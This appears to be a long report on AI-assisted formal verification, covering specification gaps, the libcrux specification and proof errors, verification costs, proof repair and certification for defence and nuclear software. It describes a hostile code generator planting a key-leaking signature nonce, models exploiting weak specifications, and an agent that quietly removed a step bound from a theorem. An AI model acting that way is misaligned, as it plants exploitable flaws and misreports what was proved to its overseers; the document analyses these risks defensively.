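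| Silent on extra behaviour | The program also sends the key record out of a diagnostic port | Listing every output and restricting each one |

Incomplete specifications do the most harm when they state only what the software must never do. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), by a firm that audits cryptographic code, describes an unverified function for checking digital signatures that could easily have been proved never to accept a forgery, yet rejected about three in four valid signatures. A signature of this type consists of two 32-byte numbers, and the usual file format puts an extra zero byte in front of a number whose top bit is 1, which happens about half the time. The function rejected any number longer than 32 bytes, so it accepted a valid signature only when neither number had the extra byte.

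The same post criticises Bertie, a program for setting up encrypted web connections that verification researchers have studied. Bertie's client checked that the server held the key in its certificate, but not that the certificate belonged to the site the user wanted. An attacker could therefore impersonate any site with a home-made certificate. Theorems about the secrecy of the exchange can all be true even when the user is connected to an impostor.

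Assumptions about the environment tend to fail at the edges of the verified code. The interlock's theorems also do not cover physical faults, such as a relay that welds itself shut or radiation that flips a bit in memory. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Users commonly found bugs in small unverified pieces of C, such as code that handled byte order on machines the project did not test. Bhargavan also reports that the developers twice found errors in the specifications themselves and had to change both the code and the proofs.

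Proving that a program doesn't leak secrets requires a different kind of theorem, one about how the program computes its answer rather than what the answer is. Suppose the operators typed four-digit codes instead of turning keys, and the controller compared the digits one by one and stopped at the first wrong one. An attacker who could measure the delay would find the code in at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000. Cryptographers prevent this by writing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is. Bhargavan warns that clever compilers can undo this protection, and says his company doesn't prove that the compiled program resists such attacks.

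### Code that does more than anyone asked

Programmers working in good faith don't usually add behaviour that nobody wants, but a hostile code generator would add whatever the theorems permit. An AI model might be hostile because someone tampered with its training, and a faulty one could add the same behaviour by accident. If the interlock had only its two original theorems, the generator could write a controller that works normally until the ten-thousandth key turn and then stays off permanently. `output_exact` rules that out, but it doesn't restrict the diagnostic port, because `output` is the only output in the formal model.

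Cryptographic signatures show how little freedom an attacker needs. In ECDSA, a common scheme, the signer has a private key *d*, reduces the message to a number *z*, and picks a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. From *k* the signer computes a public number *r*, and then

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

where *n* is a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

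*d* = (*s*·*k* − *z*)·*r*⁻¹ mod *n*

Suppose the theorem is that every signature the program produces is valid. That holds no matter how the program picks *k*. A hostile generator could compute *k* from the message using a formula that only the attacker knows. Every signature would pass verification, but the attacker could recover the key from any one of them. The specification can prevent this by defining *k* as a fixed function of the key and the message, so that each message has exactly one permitted signature.

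The seL4 proof did the same on a larger scale, since refinement excludes extra behaviour as well as wrong behaviour. It does so only for effects that the model includes, and models usually omit timing and power use. For a controller, the cheapest protection may be physical, such as leaving the diagnostic port disconnected so that nothing receives what the program sends to it.

### The dispute over libcrux

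libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust from Cryspen, the company behind the hax translator. It includes ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard that SymCrypt also implements. Its developers write the newer algorithms directly in Rust and state what the code should compute in F\*, a language with a solver-based prover.

On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published several faults in libcrux and two related libraries. Its paper *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) disputed the claim that libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance". An undated product page, Cryspen's *libcrux library*, makes the narrower claim that verification covers "large sections of its codebase". In one of the most serious faults, a 32-bit message counter wrapped round to zero without warning, after which the library would reuse numbers that must never repeat under the same key. An attacker could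 then forge messages or read them, depending on the cipher.

Bhargavan, who was Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February. He wrote that using formal verification does not make a library free of bugs, that not all of libcrux was verified yet, and that the library was still in pre-release. He acknowledged two recent bugs. One was his own mistake in the fallback code for a special processor instruction; his test machines never ran that code. The other was in an unverified wrapper. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," and said he would be very interested to hear of any, especially one that verification should have caught. He asked reviewers to work constructively and give the company time to investigate. Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation that week to state more exactly what it proves.

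Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports two errors in the ML-KEM specification and one in a proof. CE Labs is a cryptographic engineering company that Cryspen spun off in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

One specification error was a rounding constant. ML-KEM shrinks its messages by storing numbers modulo 3329 in only *d* bits, and the receiver expands each stored number *y* again with

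⌊(3329·*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds to the nearest whole number. The specification added 1664 instead. That is the right constant for the opposite operation, which divides by 3329, and somebody had evidently used it for both. The results were far off:

| *d* | *y* | Standard | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
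| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two formulas disagree on every input for all the sizes ML-KEM uses except *d* = 11, where they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero. Symbolic Software overstates the disagreement by claiming it for every size.

The other specification error concerned a step in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials by first converting them with the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. Multiplication is then quick, but someone has to convert the product back before adding anything in the ordinary form. The standard prescribes

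**u** = NTT⁻¹(**Â**ᵀ ∘ **ŷ**) + **e**₁

*v* = NTT⁻¹(**t̂**ᵀ ∘ **ŷ**) + *e*₂ + *μ*

where *μ* encodes the message and **e**₁ and *e*₂ are random noise. The specification had the inverse transform NTT⁻¹ in the line for **u** but not in the line for *v*, so it added numbers in two incompatible forms.

The Rust code was correct in both cases. A comment in the code described the missing step correctly in English, but the formal contract beside it repeated the specification's mistake.

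The faulty proof was about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095. The developer had written a lemma that every result fits in a single bit, apparently by copying the lemma for one-bit numbers. The commit that added it was meant to replace unproved assumptions with proofs.

F\* should have rejected both the false lemma and a proof linking the encryption code to the specification, but Symbolic Software found that the build never checked either one. By default, the build accepted the proofs in slow modules, including the one with the lemma, without running the solver, and no automated configuration in the repository changed that default. The encryption module was on a list of modules that the build accepted in the same way. The project's status document still marked both modules as verified for correctness, although a comment at the top of the unpacking file gave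 a weaker status.

Who was right depends partly on what counts as verified code. Symbolic Software does not claim that any of the three errors made libcrux compute a wrong answer, so Bhargavan's sentence holds if it refers only to the code that runs. His account of the process is harder to defend. He wrote that any change to the repository "must reverify all the code before being merged", but the build skipped these modules. His statement came before the report of the three errors.

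Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account, called its disclosures irresponsible, and later applied the fixes without credit. This is one side's account of the dispute, and Symbolic Software sells audits. Anyone can check its technical claims, for which it gives file names, line numbers and dates of changes in a public repository.

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) brings the total to thirteen faults in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in Signal. The fourth fault in the specifications and proofs was an assumption that could not hold. A fast version of the ML-DSA signature standard uses special Intel instructions, and its proofs relied on axioms about what those instructions do. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) found that a wrong definition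 of multiplication made some of those axioms false. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and whether their automated builds ran the proofs.

Both errors in the ML-KEM specification dated from the file's creation in August 2024, so they were public for eighteen months. Completing the proof would have exposed them, because the Rust code was correct and could not have matched the specification. If a model had written the Rust from that specification, the proof would have succeeded even though the code was wrong.

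### Models that draft specifications

Standards are mostly written in prose, formulas and pseudocode. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues point out in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that such documents are often unsuitable for proofs, so someone has to translate them into a formal specification. Requirements for a press or a reactor are usually less exact than a cryptographic standard. Language models are good at translation, so it is natural to let them write the first draft.

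Measuring how well they do it is awkward, because what people intended isn't written down in a form a program can check. Researchers use substitutes. One is to have people write a reference specification and test whether the model's draft accepts and rejects the same answers. The contract for `KeyTurned`, the Dafny function that looks for a turn in a log, shows how this works:

| Log | Answer | Contract with `<==>` | Contract with `==>` |
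|---|---|---|---|
| no turns | false (right) | accepts | accepts |
| no turns | true (wrong) | rejects | rejects |
| one turn | true (right) | accepts | accepts |
| one turn | false (wrong) | rejects | accepts |

The `==>` version accepts every right answer, so only tests with wrong answers can show that it is too loose. A draft can also be too strict and reject a right answer, but people usually notice this sooner, because no correct program can meet such a draft.

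In the early Verina results, o3 got only about half of the specifications right and did clearly better on the code. Yao's much higher score on the same benchmark doesn't measure specification writing, because his agent was given the specifications. Current models would very probably do better than o3, but they would need to do much better because errors accumulate. If each of a hundred statements in a specification had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole specification would have a 37% chance of being right.

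The risk of misinterpreting an ambiguous requirement is greatest when the same model writes both the specification and the program. For example, "The press may have power only if both operators turned their keys within ten seconds" has two readings. It could mean that both turns happened in the last ten seconds, so the power goes off soon after the operators leave the keys. It could also mean that the two turns happened within ten seconds of each other at some time in the past, so the power may stay on all day. If the model chooses the second reading, it will write the theorem that way, write a controller, and prove that the controller satisfies the theorem. The proof will be valid, but nothing in it will show that the requirement had another reading.

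Training can make this worse. Tan's models learned to exploit weak specifications that other people had written. A model rewarded for every accepted proof can succeed even more easily if it writes its own specifications, because it can make them weak. The weakest specification is `True`, which every program satisfies. Reviewers would catch that, but a slightly weakened contract is much harder to notice.

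### Testing a specification

Besides reading the specification, developers can use several methods to test it, much as they would test a program.

People still need to read the specification. A reviewer with the ML-KEM standard open could have seen that two neighbouring functions, one dividing by 3329 and the other by a power of two, shared a rounding constant. Symbolic Software says that finding the three errors took a copy of the code and a careful read. But leading experts wrote the file, and it had been public for a year and a half, so expert review is not enough.

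Running the specification takes little effort and would have exposed the error. Expanding a stored zero should give zero, but the faulty formula gives something else for *d* = 1, 4, 5 or 10. It does give zero at *d* = 11, so testing a single value of *d* could miss the error. Using the specification to encrypt a message and then decrypt it would also have exposed the error. ML-KEM encodes a 0 bit as 0 and a 1 bit as 1665, then adds noise, and the receiver rounds to the nearer value. With the wrong constant, a 0 bit becomes 832. The receiver's formula turns 832 back into 0 but 833 into 1, so the smallest positive noise flips the bit.

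Test cases for the specification need an independent source, such as official test vectors (sample inputs with the correct outputs). If the developers produce the expected answers by running their own specification, it will pass every time, even if it is wrong.

Proving consequences of the specification goes further than testing, because a consequence can cover every case. For the press, one useful consequence is that the power is off whenever nobody has turned a key in the last ten steps. This follows from `output_exact` in one line. It doesn't follow if the requirement is read as allowing the power to stay on all day, so a developer who tried to prove it under that reading would discover the ambiguity. The SymCrypt researchers proved this kind of consequence when they showed that ML-KEM's decryption failures stay below the stated bound.

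The corresponding check for an empty assumption is a proof that something satisfies it. For the range that the developer meant to write, the starting state will do:

```lean
example : ∃ h : List Input, (run h).timerA ≤ 10 :=
  ⟨[], by simp [run, start]⟩
```

Nobody could complete this proof if the inequality were backwards. A proof like this is worth requiring for every theorem that has assumptions, and a model can write most of them.

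To find out what a specification leaves open, developers can damage the program on purpose and see whether the theorems still hold. Here are some changes to the interlock:

| Change | Two original theorems | With `keys_turn_output_on` added | `output_exact` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output always off | miss it | catch it | catches it |
| A key turn sets its timer to 20 | catch it | catch it | catches it |
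| The fault record clears at the next step | catch it | catch it | catches it |
| A key turn sets its timer to 5 | miss it | miss it | catches it |
| Key turns also go to a diagnostic port | miss it | miss it | misses it |
| The loop runs twice as fast | miss it | miss it | misses it |

The developers have to decide whether each miss matters. They may decide that a shorter window is acceptable and leave the specification as it is. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping the two sides of an "and", and the theorems should still hold after them.

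In a proof assistant, to show that a theorem has caught the change, developers need to prove that the theorem is now false or find a history that violates it, as DeepMind did for the two old Signal bugs. A broken proof script is not enough, because scripts often stop working after harmless edits. In an annotation-based verifier, the solver runs again, so trying hundreds of changes takes little besides computing time, although a failure can also mean that the solver needs a new hint.

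Deliberately breaking the code and rerunning the proofs also shows whether the proofs are being checked at all. According to Symbolic Software's account of the build, an engineer could have broken libcrux's unpacking code and the default run would still have passed. The developers would have learned more from trying this once than from their status document.

Independent drafting addresses mistakes in translation. Two people, or two models from different companies, each turn the same written requirement into a formal one without seeing the other's work. A prover then tries to show that the drafts are equivalent. For the ambiguous sentence about the keys, one draft might come out as `output_needs_both_keys`, and the other might allow the output to be on whenever this holds:

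```lean
∃ m n a b, h[m]? = some a ∧ a.keyA = true ∧
           h[n]? = some b ∧ b.keyB = true ∧
           m < n + 10 ∧ n < m + 10
```

Here the operators turned keys A and B *m* and *n* steps ago, less than ten steps apart. The proof of equivalence fails on a history in which both operators turn their keys and then nothing happens for ten steps, because the second draft allows power and the first forbids it.

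Two drafts can share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did, and drafts from two copies of one model are especially likely to. A requirement that the prose omits will be missing from both drafts. When the drafts differ, the developers get a specific sequence of events to discuss and a question in plain language. Here the question is whether the press should stay on after the operators have walked away, and the people responsible for the press have to answer it.

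## What AI changes in the cost of verification

Proof used to be the largest cost of building a verified program. AI has reduced that cost, but people still have to design the program, decide what it should do and review the specification. How much a project saves depends on how much of its effort would otherwise go into the proof.

### Where seL4's effort went

seL4's developers published unusually detailed accounts of their effort, but people quote different totals for it. Kleppmann gives 20 person-years for the proof. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification together. A 2012 article claimed that verified development costs 25 times as much as development with no verification or testing. On the project's mailing list, Toby (2015), a researcher at the institute that built seL4, suggested how this had happened. The article's author had probably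 seen the 25 person-years, and a common estimate says that one person can write a simple kernel in a year.

Toby recommended a 2014 paper as the authoritative source. In it, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, count 22.7 person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, documenting and testing a prototype in Haskell, a functional language | 2.0 |
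| Rewriting the prototype in C | 0.2 |
| Writing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9.0 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8.0 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3.0 |

The whole project therefore took about ten times as much effort as the kernel alone. These figures are rough because the team counted hours rigorously only for some later work. Much of the effort went into tools that another project could reuse, and the team expected a second kernel to take 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for its verification.

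The half person-year listed for the specifications understates the work because it leaves out later corrections. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of them fixed bugs in the algorithms or design. The 8 person-years for that proof therefore include some of the work of getting the specifications right. About 80% of the proof effort went into invariants.

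The total comes to $362 per line of C. An industry rule of thumb puts certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at $1,000 per line. An earlier paper gave the rule-of-thumb figure as $10,000 because of a typing error.

### A formula for the saving

Suppose proof takes a share *s* of a project's total effort, and AI makes it *k* times cheaper without changing anything else. The remaining cost, as a fraction of the original, is

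(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The first term is the work that AI doesn't affect, so the cost can't fall below it, however large *k* is. For seL4, *s* depends on whether the tools count as proof. The proof specific to the kernel took 11 of the 22.7 person-years, so *s* is about 0.48. With the tools included, *s* is 0.88. For a second kernel, if the specifications again take half a person-year, proof takes 5.5 of the 8 person-years.

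| Project | *s* | Cost left at *k* = 10 | Cost left at *k* = 100 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, kernel-specific proof only | 0.48 | 56% | 52% | 52% |
| seL4, with the tools counted as proof | 0.88 | 21% | 13% | 12% |
| A second kernel, with the tools ready | 0.69 | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Specification and review take half the effort | 0.50 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

In the last case, a tenfold cut in the cost of proofs nearly halves the total cost, and a further tenfold cut saves less than five more percentage points. Sandia's controllers, with their simple logic and many strict requirements, are probably closer to this case than to seL4. The 12% figure for seL4 is the least useful guide to a new project, because a project that starts today with Lean and its libraries already has most of its tools.

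A modest *k* can still change a decision. Using a standard model that estimates effort from lines of code, the seL4 team put the cost of building such a kernel by ordinary methods at 4 person-years. A second verified kernel would cost the same when

2.5 + 5.5/*k* = 4

which gives a *k* of about 3.7.

The formula's weakest assumption is that nothing else changes. Models also draft code and specifications, which makes the first term smaller. But relying on an untrusted model makes it larger, because someone has to protect the theorem statements and test the specification for gaps. In the last case, if those checks add a fifth to the other half of the work, the cost at *k* = 10 is 65% of the original instead of 55%. The charge for using the model also belongs in *k*, though so far it is small compared with salaries. CryptoProver's main run cost under $500, and the estimated cost for SymCrypt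 was a few dollars per line.

### Projects that recorded the labour

For the CertiCoq proof, Claude Code relied on earlier human work. Human experts had spent several months proving a related transformation correct, and *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how the agent adapted their technique. The transformation in the new proof names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `let y = g(x) in f(y)`.

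The paper's text gives about 6,000 lines for the agent's proof and about 4,200 for the experts', while its abstract and its breakdown by file give roughly 7,800 and 5,300. By either count, the agent's proof is 40% to 50% longer.

The work took about 96 hours over five consecutive days, and the agent was active for about 63 of those hours. Paraskevopoulou sent it 114 prompts. Many only named the next case or told it to continue, but a few contained the mathematical idea. In one, she suggested that the two values must be related when a variable appears twice in a list, and sketched a way to prove it. She wrote almost no Rocq herself, apart from fixing two tactics at the end of one file. She didn't log her hours and was doing other work at the same time, so nobody can calculate the labour saved.

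The conditions also favoured the agent. It stalled when she first asked it to finish a 1,200-line proof she had abandoned months earlier. It succeeded after she started again and told it to follow the experts' finished proof. The experts had spent their months inventing the technique as well as writing it down, so dividing their months by four days would overstate *k*.

The agent's theorem was also narrower than the experts', which guarantees that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation. The experts' method requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in CertiCoq's source language and two after the transformation, so the method fails here. The agent eventually explained this with a counterexample, but it had first removed the bound on the number of steps from the theorem without saying so.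 The change came to light only during the proof of the top-level theorems. In a later post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reports that she has since used models to extend the proof to programs that run forever, though with some frustration.

Ilya Sergey's work on Move, a language for smart contracts, involved more invention. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that could use a reference to data that has since changed or disappeared. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new design for the checker, with a proof of soundness in Lean. Sergey, a coauthor, used Claude Code to produce about 39,000 lines, including tests and a parser, in 27 working days. The soundness proofs took 13 of those days, and nobody had written them on paper first.

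Nowacki and colleagues say that such a development would traditionally take a person-year, while slides by Lean FRO give Sergey's estimate of the time without AI as five to six months. At 21 working days a month, AI made the work about nine times faster by the first estimate and four to five times faster by the second. Nowacki and colleagues also conjecture that an expert's costs fall "by an order of magnitude or more", but only the first estimate comes close to supporting that.

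Most benchmarks give the model the statements it has to prove, so they don't test whether it can come up with them. In the Move proof, the agent proposed most of the 35 clauses of the main invariant. When a case failed, it suggested ways to strengthen the invariant, and Sergey decided whether to keep, reword or reject each one. The agent was less useful when the whole approach was wrong. Once, it kept trying to show that all live references are connected, which is false for references that the program created separately, and the proof needed a different argument.

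People also spent effort checking that the definitions were right. They compared the formal checker with the real one on 156 programs from Move's test suite. For 31 programs, they also proved that the theorem's 23 assumptions can hold, so the theorem is not vacuous.

The most dramatic figure comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, which reports translating all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook to Lean with about two person-days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The company could define a correct translation once and check every statement against that definition. In the formula, this makes *s* almost 1, so the result shows little about projects that need a new specification. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the ordinary situation, in which the agent completes many hard steps but still needs a person to manage the project.

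All these speed-ups are the authors' estimates, and none of the projects had a control group. The figures for work without an agent come from memory or from a different proof. A controlled study would give comparable experts the same program and specification, with and without an agent, and log their hours. People whose agent failed are also less likely to publish. The results are good evidence that experts can now finish such proofs in weeks, but weak evidence for any particular value of *k*.

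### Why proofs break

A proof stays valid for the program it describes. If the developers never change the program and archive their tools, the proof needs no further work. Most programs change, though, and so do the tools. A proof script depends on definitions, on the names of lemmas and on the order in which goals appear, so a change to any of these can stop it from working even when the theorem is still true. Here are some changes to the interlock:

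| Change | Effect on the theorems | Effect on the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The window becomes twelve steps | They need a new number | The old scripts should still work |
| The timers count up instead of down | The main ones stay the same | They need a new invariant |
| A new Lean release renames a lemma about lists | None | They fail until someone updates the name |
| A supervisor can clear a fault | `fault_keeps_output_off` is now false | Nobody can repair them |

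If a supervisor can clear a fault, people have to decide what the press should guarantee instead. An agent told to make the proofs pass again might make that decision for them by weakening the theorem.

Proofs in annotation-based verifiers can also break when the solver changes or the code is edited slightly. A solver searches using heuristics and stops after a time limit, so a new version may miss a proof that the old one found. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) notes that new provers make many things easier to prove and some harder, even when the code is still correct. Lean FRO cites this brittleness as a reason de Moura moved on from Z3 to Lean. Using several tools together adds to the problem, and Klaus and colleagues list mismatched Lean versions among the difficulties in their pipeline.

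The 2014 seL4 paper describes what some changes cost before AI:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Effort to prove it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day to write | Two to three days |
| A call that combines several existing ones | A day to design and write | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
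| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

A reply capability lets a program answer a request once. Adding it was a small change, but the kernel had to create and delete these capabilities as it ran, and those operations are safe only under many conditions. Some of these conditions turned out to be false in the new setting, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The work a change requires depends heavily on how many invariants it affects, and the number of lines can be a poor guide to that work. The paper notes that the team has less work in one respect, since it no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

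### Agents that repair proofs

Nowacki and colleagues found AI most effective at proof repair. Adding vectors to the Move proof required uniform changes to more than 30 files, which the agent finished in a day. Adding types with several variants took five days. The agent proposed a representation that didn't solve the main difficulty, so a person had to design another, which let an important lemma hold without special cases. This change needed a new idea, as reply capabilities did in seL4. AI seems to have removed much of the work of repetitive changes, but less of the work of changes that need new ideas.

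Ochem's example is a proof he had written in SPARK seven years earlier, for some routines that copy data securely between areas of memory. The code hadn't changed, but the proof no longer passed the latest prover. He estimated that repairing it would take several days of focused work, which he had never found time for. With a few general hints from him, a coding agent finished the repair in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. He then had the agent rework the proof to reduce the prover's workload, which lowered the time limit per check from 600 seconds to 120.

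Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is a single case, and the baseline is his own estimate. The case was also favourable, because the code already contained assertions explaining why it was correct. But the repair is public, so anyone can run the prover on it and check that the agent did not change the contracts.

Spiwack, who is more sceptical about AI-written programs, agrees about proof repair. He found that agents are effective at updating the proofs affected by a change, and that they add missing lemmas in other files without being asked. He also mentions a verified garbage collector that Nik Swamy used AI to move from one version of F\* to another. This still took considerable work, though less than a manual port would have.

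### Repairing a proof or writing it again

Maintainers may inherit problems like those in Spiwack's own project, a puzzle solver whose proof file ended up with more than 7,000 lines he didn't understand. When the agent took a long time, he couldn't tell whether it was lost or the proof was badly organized, so he couldn't build the custom tactics that would have made later changes easier. Someone who writes a clumsy proof by hand notices that it is painful to work with and reorganizes it, but when an agent does the work, a larger bill may be the only sign that the proof is clumsy.

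Developers can instead discard the broken proof and have a model write another for the same theorem, so that nobody has to understand either version. This looks practical for a target the size of CryptoProver's, whose proof took less than half a day. Developers can also keep the intermediate lemma statements and discard only the scripts, so that the model doesn't have to find the invariants again.

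Developers can have AI rewrite a proof only if a capable model is available when they need it. Paraskevopoulou worries that a commercial provider can change a model's price, abilities or availability without warning, and notes that nobody can exactly reproduce the process that generated her proof. A weapon or reactor may stay in service for decades, but the model that wrote its proofs may be gone within a few years. Its successor will probably be better at proofs, but the developers can't guarantee that they will be allowed to use it or that it will succeed.

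Keeping proofs readable is a sensible precaution where people are likely to change the program, even if it takes more work at first. For the Move proof, Sergey kept making the agent split its work into small named lemmas. This made the proof easier for him to audit and kept each part short enough for the agent to handle. Readability matters less for a controller that nobody intends to change. Its developers can archive the finished proof object, as long as newer kernels can still read its format.

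### Whether verification will become mainstream

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than that of the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheaper proofs would reverse that comparison for many systems. He also expected AI to increase demand for proofs, because developers would rather have a proof than review large amounts of generated code. He thought the remaining obstacle would soon be cultural, since people would have to notice that the methods had become practical.

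Going by the seL4 figures, verifying a second kernel would take 6 person-years on top of the 2 needed for the kernel itself. If AI cut the proof work to a tenth, verification would add about one person-year, half of it for the specifications. With similar savings elsewhere, verification would make sense for many more systems.

For ordinary software, Spiwack's experience in September 2026 suggests that proofs still slow development, even with an agent. The agent let him write the program and its proof much faster than he could have by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing only the program himself, despite his background in program proofs. He had to keep correcting the specification, and he still had to read the code because the specification didn't cover whether the algorithm was sensible. He usually spent his weekly allowance of model use in under two days, and cheaper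 models did very badly. He guesses that generating the proofs cost about a hundred times as much as generating the program.

He ran one small experiment, testing an extreme version in which the model wrote nearly everything. He also acknowledges that he sells expert services, which gives him some interest in experts still being needed. Even so, he considers the evidence that proofs are getting cheaper "pretty strong". Lean FRO also sees a need for other tools, and argues in its slides that verification needs faster conventional automation as well as generative AI.

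Much of this disagreement comes from different baselines. Kleppmann compares AI-written proofs with handwritten ones, and the evidence from 2026, including the four weeks that DeepMind reports for Signal, supports his claim that proofs have become much cheaper. Spiwack compares a verified program with an unverified one, which is the choice most software companies face. These companies can decline the extra expense of a proof, and the evidence so far doesn't show that many will pay for one.

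Developers of weapon control or reactor protection systems must already pay for extensive testing, review and documentation, so they would compare the cost of a proof with the cost of that work. The possible losses from a failure are so large that a proof may often have been worth its old price, yet few such projects used one, so cost can't have been the only obstacle. Cheaper proofs will help these developers only if the authorities that approve their systems accept a proof in place of some of the existing work.

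## Getting AI-written proofs accepted in defence and nuclear systems

A developer with a checked proof still needs a certifier's permission to deploy the program. The certifier has to judge the whole system and may have to defend that judgement years later. A proof shows that the program meets its specification, but it does not record why each part of the program exists, who reviewed the specification, or which compiler produced the machine code in the device.

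### What a certifier needs besides the proof

Certifiers expect an auditor to be able to trace each written requirement to the theorem, code and tests that meet it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the press, the two-key rule traces to `output_needs_both_keys`, then to the `step` and `output` functions, and then to a test in which only one operator turns a key. Tracing from code back to requirements can reveal problems the theorems don't cover. Code that reports key turns through a diagnostic port violates no theorem about `output`, but it doesn't trace back to any requirement, so an auditor who starts from the code should find it.

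The certifier also needs evidence about the object code, the machine code that the device runs. If the proof covers only the C source, the developers can compile with CompCert, verify the binary separately, or test the compiled program on the real hardware, as most projects do.

Configuration control means recording the exact version of everything that goes into the product and its evidence, so that the fielded program is the one the certifier approved. An AI-written proof adds the kernel, the proof libraries and the finished proof to that record. Developers can recheck the proof without keeping the AI model, because checking doesn't repeat the model's search.

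### Aviation's rules for tools

The rules for civil aircraft show which tools in such a project need separate approval. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers of Level A software need evidence that it meets each of 71 objectives.

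A companion document, DO-333, lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must never report a false property as true, and the developers must justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code and want credit for the object code, they must also show that compilation preserves the property. Developers who replace tests with proofs must show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing beyond what they call for. They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

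DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it does what its users rely on it to do, in the environment where they use it. DO-330 defines five levels of qualification effort, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For Level A software, a tool that could introduce an error into the program needs TQL-1. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developers also use its result to justify skipping other work.

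Here is how these rules would apply to a project that uses AI to write and prove a controller:

| Tool | What checks its output | Needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the C code | Reviews, the proof and tests | No |
| Model that writes the proof | The kernel | No |
| Kernel | Nothing | Yes, at TQL-5 or TQL-4 |
| Translator from C into the proof assistant | Nothing | Yes |
| Compiler | Tests of the compiled program | Usually not |
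| Model that reviews the specification in place of a person | Nothing | Yes |

The model that writes the proof doesn't need to be qualified, because the kernel checks its output. Nothing checks the kernel's result, so the kernel does need to be qualified. The model that writes the code needs to be qualified unless other checks cover every objective for code, including those a proof doesn't address, such as traceability and coding standards.

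The use in the last row is the hardest to get accepted, because there is no accepted way to qualify a model as a reviewer. Its users would have to state which kinds of specification error the model finds and show that it finds them reliably. Even if it caught all 300 errors planted in a trial, its miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule, and real errors may not resemble the planted ones. A model can still suggest possible errors to human reviewers, provided that they do the required review themselves.

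Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool. Lean's developers released three sets of kernel fixes in the summer of 2026. Each time, a project with a qualified kernel would have had to choose between keeping a version with a known bug and repeating part of the qualification. A short independent kernel that rarely changes would be easier to qualify, and the project could run the newest official kernel as an extra check.

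A certificate for the kernel also gives less assurance than it suggests, because at TQL-5 the evidence comes mostly from testing the tool on its intended uses. These tests would probably have missed the bugs of that summer, which took deliberately constructed files to trigger. For proofs from an untrusted writer, the strict checking tools matter more than the qualification paperwork.

### What the Air Force requires of nuclear weapon software

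The Department of the Air Force's public *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022) covers software that helps to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also applies to programmable chips. It exempts software that the Department of Energy produces and qualifies for its own equipment, as long as the software runs in the environment it was qualified for. The components that Sandia designs therefore come mainly under a different authority.

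The strictest review in the manual is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, which applies to software that can start, alter or validate a critical command. Its reviewers must come from outside the developers' company, whereas DO-178C lets a colleague of the programmer provide an independent check. The reviewers also sign nondisclosure agreements, and the developers can't hire them for the same work for at least three years.

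The reviewers have to consider that someone may have planted a fault on purpose. They write their own requirements and procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions, and they keep their methods from the developers. This suits code from an untrusted model well, because the developers' theorems can't rule out behaviour the developers never thought of, and a second group with its own list might think of it.

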